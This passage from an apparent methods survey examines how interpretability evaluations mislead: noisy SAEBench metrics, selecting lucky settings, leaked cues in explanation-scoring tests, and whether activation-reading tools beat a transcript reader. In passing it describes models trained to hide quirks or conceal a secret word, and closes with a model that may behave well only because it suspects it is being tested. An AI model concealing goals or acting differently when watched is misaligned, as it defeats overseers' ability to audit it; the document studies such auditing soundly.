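The last column below is calculated from Chanin's figures. It gives the expected gain from picking the best of 50 equally good settings if each score had an independent error of the size shown.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Gain from best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
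| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

All these errors are below 0.03, so the example above is pessimistic for SAEBench. Luck would add less than half a point on sae-probes, but an amount equal to half the average score on TPP.

But rerunning a test on one dictionary doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one architecture, each from three random seeds. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine metrics, each seed produced a different winner. If the variants were equal and the winners random, this would happen on three in eight metrics, so the result is about what noise would produce. A researcher who trains each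 variant once and keeps the best is therefore selecting largely for a lucky seed.

The researcher can also choose among versions of a metric. On these similar dictionaries, the rankings from sparse probing with *k* = 1 latent and *k* = 10 latents had a correlation of −0.4, so a researcher could often find a *k* that favours their own variant.

Some metrics would mislead a researcher even without noise. Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations with known directions and checked whether the dictionaries with higher scores had recovered those directions better. For SCR with 500 latents removed, the rank correlation between score and recovery was −0.64, so tuning on this score would tend to select worse dictionaries. With ten latents removed, the correlation was +0.65, but a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends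 abandoning both SCR and TPP.

### Choices about how to run the test

For automated explanations, choices about the test can affect the score more than the dictionary does. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. They compared the effects with those of switching between three dictionary architectures, using dictionaries for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

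Architecture accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variance in scores. This maximum came from the detection test on Apertus, where the choice of text accounted for 50 per cent. In that test, a language model judges whether a passage activates the latent. In the simulation test on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent and architecture for less than 7 per cent. Van der Ben and colleagues call these estimates approximate because they did not test every combination of choices.

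The shares seem to describe the scores of individual latents, and averages over the 250 or so latents in each experiment were steadier. The average detection score on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, enough for a researcher to raise the reported score considerably by trying all four collections and reporting only the best. In most of the tests, the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence against picking out individual latents by their scores than against comparing averages on a fixed test.

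In these results, rewording an explanation barely changed how latents scored relative to one another in the simulation and detection tests, but it changed their scores a great deal in the fuzzing test, where the model judges marked tokens. A researcher who tunes the explaining model's prompt on fuzzing scores may therefore be selecting a style of wording.

With circuits, the researcher's choices can change the conclusion as well as the score. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would describe the same network in the same way, a consistency that an auditor under the EU's AI Act might require. Mahale studied GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the threshold, the faithfulness metric and what replaces the removed components. Every option came from published software. A fixed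 program then turned each circuit into a short statement, for example that the behaviour is concentrated in a few components in late layers.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of these combinations, was that the behaviour is in early layers, and the next most common, from 28 per cent, was that it is in late layers. When Mahale compared only combinations with the same faithfulness metric, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4 per cent of pairs still led to different statements.

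The headline figure probably overstates the disagreement among circuits that anyone would publish. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the network's 32,491 edges, and circuits of that size picked the correct one of two names on about 51 per cent of prompts, which is close to chance. Much of the disagreement also came from comparing tiny circuits with huge ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and counted only whether the statements named the same group of layers, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carried some information.

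Even 27 per cent is a lot for an auditor, although the study covers a single model and task. A researcher could run several reasonable analyses, keep the one with the neatest explanation and report an accurate faithfulness score for it. Even if that score were corrected for luck, readers would not know that a different threshold had pointed to the other end of the network.

### Choosing with validation data

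The standard remedy is to fit each method on one part of the data, choose among methods and settings on a second part, called validation data, and report the score on a third. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used this design in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether sparse autoencoders help to build better probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with five ordinary kinds of probe, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and ten settings for each. For each of 113 datasets, the practitioner picks the probe with the highest AUC on validation data and records its AUC on test data. They then repeated the exercise, letting the practitioner also choose probes that read dictionary latents. If dictionaries help, the average test AUC should rise.

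With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding candidate probes can lower the test score because each one is another chance for a mediocre probe to do well on validation data by luck. Dictionary probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either, although the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets in some of those conditions.

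The design works only when the validation data resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes in two cases where they don't, using mislabelled training data in one and changed prompts, such as translations, in the other. Choosing a probe by validation score would have been misleading there, so they fixed one dictionary probe in advance and compared it with logistic regression, which did better in both cases.

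The researchers did not keep the test data entirely separate. To choose among the many available dictionaries, they compared average test AUC across all the datasets and kept the dictionaries with the most active latents. This is tuning on the test data, but it favoured the dictionaries, which still did worse than the ordinary probes, and chance has little effect on an average over 113 datasets. They also ran the experiments on the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which may have helped those probes a little. Neither choice seems to have had a large enough effect to overturn the result.

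The paper also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for dictionary probes that combined latents from every token of the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, dictionary probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6 per cent of them. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, and used validation data to choose when to apply it, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

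### Steering and unlearning

Choosing a setting by test score is harder to justify in steering, because the user may have no test score to choose by. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have hidden quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. To look for a quirk, they averaged the difference in activations between the altered model and the original, and added the result to the altered model's activations as it generated text. One language model then read the output and guessed the quirk, and another, which was given the answer, rated the guess from 1 to 5.

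They did this at three layers and reported the best of the three average ratings. If the layers were equally good and their errors independent, this would raise the result by about 0.85 standard deviations. The error bars are computed from the winning layer alone, so they don't include the uncertainty from picking it. They used the same rule for every model, which keeps comparisons between models roughly fair. But an auditor with an unfamiliar model could not pick the layer this way, because the ratings depend on already knowing the quirk, so the auditor would match the reported score only by happening to choose the best layer.

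A steering evaluation could avoid this by choosing the layer and strength on some quirks and reporting results on others. The strength matters especially because stronger steering usually changes the target behaviour more but makes the text less coherent, so the best compromise may differ between behaviours.

Unlearning involves a similar compromise, because researchers usually try to remove as much of a target body of knowledge from a model as possible while keeping its other abilities above some minimum. Suppose a researcher tries 50 unlearning strengths and accepts only those that lower the score on a general knowledge test by less than one point. Some strengths will pass because the test happened to underestimate the damage, and these are often the strongest, which also remove the most target knowledge. The chosen strength will therefore tend to do more harm on new questions than reported.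 Chanin's audit left out SAEBench's unlearning test because it requires chat models, so the audit doesn't estimate the noise in that score.

### Tuning on known answers

Another problem is that hyperparameters tuned on a ground-truth testbed may work only for answers planted in the same way. Testing on more data from the same testbed would not reveal this. The problem resembles sampling bias (L3.3), except that the unrepresentative sample is made up of networks rather than patients.

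Researchers can build a network with a known circuit by writing a program and compiling it with a tool named Tracr. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) warn against tuning circuit methods on such networks. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A threshold that separates the circuit from the zeros may be far too low for an ordinary network, in which nearly every component has some effect.

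They instead trained each network to follow a known circuit. During training, they swapped activations between pairs of inputs, in both the program and the network, and penalised the network when its output did not change as the program's did. They also penalised it when swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output. The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 networks, whose weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

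Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the InterpBench networks and found that ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. The networks turned out to have very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they followed the circuit perfectly. If so, attribution patching ranked low partly because of how the testbed was made, and a researcher who used InterpBench to choose a method for a language model could reject it for the wrong reason. Another gradient method, which averages over several points between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

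The known answer can also depend on a setting, such as the value used to replace activations. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the planted circuit affected the output. When they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

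Their scoring rule avoids one kind of tuning. They varied ACDC's threshold and scored how well it separated true connections from false ones over the whole range, so they never had to pick the best threshold. But someone studying an ordinary network has to pick one, and the score doesn't show how to do that or how much a poor choice would worsen the results.

Small changes to a testbed can affect whether a metric appears valid. When Chanin varied the artificial activations in reasonable ways, the correlation between SCR at its usual setting and how well the true directions were recovered ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tested SCR on only one version could therefore have reached a very different conclusion depending on which version they used.

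*The Model Organism Lottery* gives similar evidence from language models. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 models by training three quirks into two base models in several ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The methods for finding the quirks still gave very different results across models with the same quirk. They often did worst when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's normal post-training, which is probably closer to how real models acquire unwanted behaviors than the usual extra round of training on a narrow topic.

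The differences were even larger when a second model learned the quirk by imitating the first. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in the imitators. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gap isn't just variation between training runs. However, the researchers tested this only for the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect.

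The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and between base models, so no single recipe is reliably the hardest. In these experiments, a score on one recipe was a poor guide to the score on another, and there is little reason to expect the best layer or strength to be more stable. Szablewski and colleagues did not measure how much performance an interpretability method loses when it is tuned on one recipe and used on another.

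### Has reusing test sets done much harm elsewhere?

Image classification provides the strongest reason to doubt that tuning on a testbed matters much. For years, thousands of researchers tuned their models on the same few public test sets. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), this reuse appears to invalidate the statistical guarantees of a held-out test.

To measure how much tuning on a test set raises scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent across a broad range of models, but it fell less for newer ones. Newer models should have lost more accuracy if the drop had come from years of tuning on the old test set.

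The following year, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) repeated the exercise with ImageNet, a much larger collection. Accuracy fell again, which the paper attributed to slightly harder images. The ranking of the models was almost unchanged, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set during the contest and a second test set decides the winner. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

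*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the result as deeply surprising. There are several explanations, and most depend on conditions that small interpretability testbeds don't meet.

The most important condition is the size of the testbed. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 0.2 points. The luckiest of a million such models would score about one point above its true accuracy. With 230 prompts, the luckiest of 50 equally good settings would score nearly seven points too high. When the claim is about networks or tasks in general, the relevant sample size is the number of networks or tasks tested, which is smaller still. InterpBench's comparison used 16 networks, and SCR and TPP use two datasets each.

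Reusing a test also causes less bias when the test has many classes, according to theoretical work cited in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI systems that do machine-learning research. ImageNet has a thousand classes. Most probing datasets have two, as does the task of deciding whether a component is in a planted circuit.

The harm from reusing a testbed also depends on what researchers do with the scores. *The Ladder* (2015), which proposes a safer kind of leaderboard, points out that reuse does little harm if researchers only check whether their latest entry scores well above the previous best. Differences of a point or less between dictionary variants don't meet that condition, and most metrics in Chanin's audit could not separate the variants.

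Reusing test data can do serious harm when researchers use it more intensively. In an experiment from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst measures on held-out data how strongly each variable correlates with the label, builds a classifier from these measurements, and tests it on the same data. The classifier's score is too high, and neither cross-validation nor bootstrap resampling fixes the problem. Searching a dictionary for latents is much more like this experiment than like submitting one more image classifier.

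*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often ordinary tuning selects a setting that does worse on new data than one already tried. This did not happen in about 60 per cent of tuning runs, and repeated cross-validation reduced the problem compared with a single validation set. But a good setting can still have an inflated score. In the example with 50 settings of varying quality, tuning found a better setting but overstated its score by nearly five points.

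The image results probably apply to large differences between methods. When Chanin compared four very different dictionaries, the metrics ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for four similar dictionaries. So a wide gap between two methods on a reused testbed is likely to be real, but a gap of a point or two between variants of one method may well be due to chance, especially if one variant was tuned more.

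Researchers could test this directly, the way Recht and colleagues did. Gupta and colleagues added 69 networks to InterpBench after their comparison, so anyone who tuned a method on the original 16 could run it with the same settings on the new ones and see how far the score falls. A private test set would also work if its owner builds it the same way as the public one.

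## Can a method score well from information it should not have?

It can. In some public tests of automated explanations, the way the test items were built reveals the answers, so a rule that ignores the explanation can outscore the language models that read it. This is leakage through an illegitimate feature (L2).

If a score is meant to show that an explanation is right, any cue that gives the answer without the explanation is illegitimate. The same information can be harmless elsewhere in the study. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the judge had to know the planted quirk to rate guesses about it, but the guesses would have been worthless if the guessing model had known it too.

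A researcher can check for leaked information by removing the explanation or tool being tested and measuring how much of the score remains. To test an explanation, they can measure how well rules score without using it. If the tool reads activations, they can have a model answer from the input text alone.

### How fuzzing and simulation are scored

Chen tried explanation-free rules on the simulation and fuzzing tests described earlier. In a simulation test, a language model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, pooled over all tokens in all passages.

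In a fuzzing test, where the model judges marked tokens, the latent fires somewhere in the positive items and nowhere in the negative ones. The score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives judged "yes" + share of negatives judged "no")

Guessing gives 0.5, whatever the mix of positive and negative items.

### Three cues in the test items

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores latents with explanations and test results. Chen drew 500 latents at random from a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. The site stores 17-token passages cropped around the token where the latent fires most strongly, so the peak is on the centre token in 91.3 per cent of the activating passages. In a simulation test, a rule that predicts 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere gets an average correlation of 0.73.

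A simple case shows why this rule does so well. Suppose a latent is tested on 20 passages that activate it and five that don't, and in each of the 20 it fires only on the centre token, always with the same strength. The rule is wrong about only five of the 425 tokens, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the true activations.

In fuzzing, the cue is the position and number of the marks. For a positive item, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum, which nearly always includes the centre. A negative item has no activations, so the program marks randomly chosen positions. But it resets the random seed before choosing, so the marks fall in the same places in every negative item for a latent, and almost never on the centre. The program also marks too many tokens in the negative items, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in the positive ones.

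Either difference is enough for a rule to get nearly every item right. One rule is to judge "yes" if the centre token is marked, and another is to do so if the number of marks differs from the number the program puts on negative items. The last column gives the average for the language models whose judgements Neuronpedia stores.

| Test items | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
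| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 500 latents | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small, 500 latents | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 latents | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings, 50 latents | One fixed position unmarked | 0.978 | None stored |

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code after inferring which version the site had used. If the inferred seed is wrong, the marks in the negative items would be in different places. With random positions, the centre rule's expected accuracy is only 0.880, and it beats the language models on 523 of 1,001 stored runs. The result for the number of marks is more secure because it doesn't depend on their positions.

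The cue varies between programs. The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552 there. Delphi no longer centres passages by default, but it marks one position in every negative item, three quarters of the way through the passage. It marks that position in only 4.3 per cent of positive items. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so rules of this kind cannot be applied to them.

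The remaining cue is the order of the passages. In 2023, OpenAI released explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, together with GPT-4's simulated activations. The test for each neuron combines the passages that activate it most with random ones, and the released files list the five top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five passages and 0 elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

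This result shows a weakness in the pooled correlation. A scorer can do well with information about which passages activate a neuron, even without information about which words in them activate it. A scorer given only each passage's true average activation would get 0.288. The result is not evidence that GPT-4 used information it should not have had, because GPT-4 never saw this order and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data.

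### How much can the marks give away?

Chen also proves a limit on the balanced accuracy of any rule that reads only the marks. Let P₊(*m*) be the share of positive items with marking *m*, and P₋(*m*) the share of negative items with it. Here *m* can be the full set of marked positions or just their number. Suppose the rule judges "yes" with probability *g*(*m*). It then accepts a share Σ *g*(*m*)P₊(*m*) of the positives and rejects a share 1 − Σ *g*(*m*)P₋(*m*) of the negatives, so

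balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + Σ *g*(*m*)(P₊(*m*) − P₋(*m*))]

The best possible rule makes *g*(*m*) equal to 1 for every marking that is more common among positives, and 0 for every other marking. The sum then adds up all the positive differences between the two distributions, which is the definition of their total variation distance, TV. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

For example, suppose 50 per cent of positive items have one mark, 30 per cent have two and 20 per cent have three, while the shares for negative items are 10, 30 and 60 per cent. One is the only number of marks that is more common among positive items than negative ones. The difference is 0.4, so no rule that uses only the number of marks can score above 0.7. Answering "yes" whenever an item has exactly one mark reaches this limit.

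Counting marks scores 0.969 on the GPT-2 items, so by the same bound, the total variation distance between the counts must average at least 0.938, where 1 would mean no overlap.

If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero and every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5. A test builder could make them identical by giving each negative item the marks of a randomly chosen positive item for the same latent. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test it. It would not remove every cue, because a language model also processes the words and might detect that the marks in negative items fall on unremarkable ones.

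*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a partial version of the remedy. In its test, the evaluator gets no written explanation, sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose marked random tokens in the odd passage, as many as the average number of marked tokens in the activating passages, rounded down. This removes most of the difference in the number of marks, but the distributions can still differ. If the activating passages have one, one, three and three marks, the odd one will be the only passage with two.

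### Do the cues change any conclusions?

An easy test can still rank explanations correctly if the cue helps all of them equally. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. Jev simulated 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on new 64-token passages. The new passages were cut from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and the centre rule's correlation on them was 0.003.

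Before the analysis, Chen wrote down that it would count as harm if Jev's scores on the stored passages agreed more closely with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new passages. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the new passages, so the test did not show that the cue reorders latents.

The test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen tried the same criterion on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it reliably detected harm only when the cue had a weight of at least 0.7. A further test examined whether the cue changes which of several explanations looks best. It was inconclusive because two halves of the same data disagreed about as often as the two sets of passages did.

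Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and the score fell for 44 of the 49 latents. The new passages are also longer and include a larger share of random text, so the cue may not explain the whole difference.

Jev's scores evidently depended on the explanations. When Chen swapped the explanations between latents, Jev kept only 6 per cent of its score on the stored passages, and its score on the new ones fell to 0.013. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model much smaller than the usual scorers, also fell on the new passages, from 0.194 to 0.019.

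There is less evidence about the language models that produced the stored fuzzing scores. Among the 50 latents Chen examined for this, each model had only 16 items on which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 positives whose centre was unmarked and rejected all five negatives whose centre was marked, so they did not seem to follow the centre cue. They tended to be more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well, but this could mean either that they used the number of marks or just that latents which fire sharply are easier to judge.

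A scorer trained on these passages can learn to rely on the cue. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens a latent fires on, and it scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 per cent of that. On the new passages, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and loses its advantage when the explanations are swapped. Jev fails this standard on the stored passages because the centre rule does better, even though swapping the explanations shows that Jev was using the real ones. Failing the standard therefore means that the items are too easy to support a claim about the explanation, not that the scorer took a shortcut. For stored scores, swapping the explanations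 is the more informative check.

### Masks and explanations that reveal the label

Researchers who explain image classifiers had met a similar problem some years earlier. An attribution method rates how much each pixel contributed to a classification, and researchers often test the ratings by hiding pixels. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test from 2019, they remove the pixels rated most important and train a new classifier on the rest. If its accuracy falls a lot, the ratings were presumably good.

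But the pattern of hidden pixels can reveal the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two models together, a selector that picks the important pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels alone. With one such method, the predictor classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel, even though one pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit. The selector, which receives the whole image, had in effect classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, for example one corner for a 3 and another for a 7.

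Jethani and colleagues prove that this is always possible when the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes. Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the new classifier can learn the same code. Their remedy, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating model on images in which each pixel has an independent 50 per cent chance of being hidden. The pattern of hidden pixels is then unrelated to the label, so the model can learn only from the visible pixels. Matching the marks in fuzzing would work for the same reason.

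Attribution methods that were not trained to pass on a code also have this problem. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area strongly affected the results of pixel-removal tests. For instance, a removed area shaped like a bird suggests a bird even if every pixel in it is grey. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps with noisy estimates. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this prevents a classifier from using the mask to predict the label. ROAD also avoids retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent. However, experiments in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) suggest that ROAD remains sensitive to some ways of post-processing the ratings, which is a separate problem from leakage through the mask.

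Leakage can also occur when an attribution method starts from one label and looks for pixels that support it, as many methods do. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that such a method can make the chosen label look more certain than the full image justifies, because it hides evidence for other labels. If a scrawled digit could be a 4 or a 9 and the method shows only the strokes that suggest a 9, an evaluator will be too confident that it is a 9. Methods that consider all the labels together do not leak on average.

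Written explanations can state the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how well explanations of a model's output helped a second model, the simulator, predict that output. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human-written explanations leaked in a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

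Hase and colleagues did not consider leaking explanations bad, since people naturally mention their conclusion when they explain it. They wanted to know whether an explanation did anything more. For each item, they compared the simulator's success with the input and explanation together against its success with the input alone. They then averaged this gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the midpoint:

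LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 35 points, while the other ten lower it by 5. The ordinary average gain is 31 points, but the LAS score is 15. A later paper, *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), warns that the adjustment may fail when leakage is very frequent. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3 per cent, so the score is noisy and a few unusual explanations can change it greatly.

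### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the input?

The comparison with the input alone matters just as much for methods that translate activations into words. In these methods, a language model called a verbalizer receives activations from the network under study, the target, and answers questions about them. If the target has just processed "United States" and the verbalizer answers that the currency is the dollar, the verbalizer may have got the currency from the target's activations. It may also have got only the country from them and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

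Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on six kinds of factual question used in earlier studies. Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into the verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions from the activations of a whole passage. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received the input text and the question but no activations.

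With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the baseline both answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38 per cent. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68 per cent, LIT 61 per cent and Patchscopes 27 per cent. LIT beat the baseline on some kinds of question, such as, with Llama, which sport an athlete plays. But a verbalizer could have achieved these average scores without learning anything about the target beyond what it had read.

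To test whether verbalizers could be working this way, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64 per cent. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain LIT's scores, although this doesn't prove that LIT used them that way.

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but both verbalizers scored zero on all six kinds of question. In another version, the people had real countries and foods, shuffled so that names no longer suggested the right answers. The verbalizers did badly again. Their answers matched the original pairings better than the shuffled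 ones the target had learned, so the answers seem to have been based on the names.

The zeros may have another cause. A network can have learned someone's favourite drink without representing it in the activations the verbalizer receives, in which case no method could have read it from those activations.

The reverse experiment is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on the invented facts and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. A faithful verbalizer should have found no answers in these activations, but LIT averaged 27 per cent correct and Patchscopes 37 per cent. They did no better when the target had learned the facts too, averaging 24 and 35 per cent. (These averages are calculated from the scores for each kind of question.) Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, as each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer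 must have learned those possible answers in its own training.

These were 8-billion-parameter models and mostly questions with short factual answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers are more faithful.

### Do interpretability tools help to predict behaviour?

A year later, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared newer tools with a reader of the transcript, using larger models and more realistic questions. The paper introduced CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program in which the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared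 in only one of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. A language model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits with a clear result, meaning a change of at least 50 points or at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that CHIVE had selected as worth testing.

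Some of the predicting models could also use a tool that reads the target's activations: a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its latents, an activation oracle that answers questions about activations, or a natural-language autoencoder that describes an activation in free text. The models could not edit the prompt or change activations, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

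| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a smaller target, Qwen3-8B. They also varied the number of tool calls and tokens read, and had another model optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight. Such tuning usually inflates a method's score, which makes the lack of any gain more convincing.

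The model that described each edit had no access to the edit's result, so its description couldn't hint at it. CHIVE's investigator is a Claude model, so a Claude predictor might have had an advantage, but the results were much the same with GPT-5.5 as the predictor.

The tools changed between 8 and 16 per cent of the yes-or-no predictions, mostly towards "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that made no difference but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript. The output stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that had an effect.

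The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor that read them. In one conversation, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor that saw only the transcript got this right.

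These results seem to conflict with earlier studies in which the same kinds of tool helped to find hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in those studies, researchers had fine-tuned the behaviour into the model, and the fine-tuning left traces in the activations. For example, if a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. Using such traces is legitimate for showing that a tool can find quirks planted by fine-tuning, but they are an illegitimate feature if the claim is about behaviour in general, because behaviour that arises naturally may not leave them.

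One might reply that the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training had ended before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. This is weaker evidence than the main test, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally hinted at them.

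A model might also have special access to its own workings, which would give it an advantage over an outside reader. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to predict the effects of edits on Qwen, then repeated the experiment for edits on Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, and it is unclear why the results differ.

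The main objection to CHIVE is that it tests interpretability tools where they are least needed, since anyone who can run the target can edit the prompt and see what happens. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, the researchers accept that their test is only a proxy for the uses they care about. One of them adds in a comment that the tools are more likely to help where such experiments are hard to design. For example, a model may behave well only because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and a researcher may be unable to write a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion.

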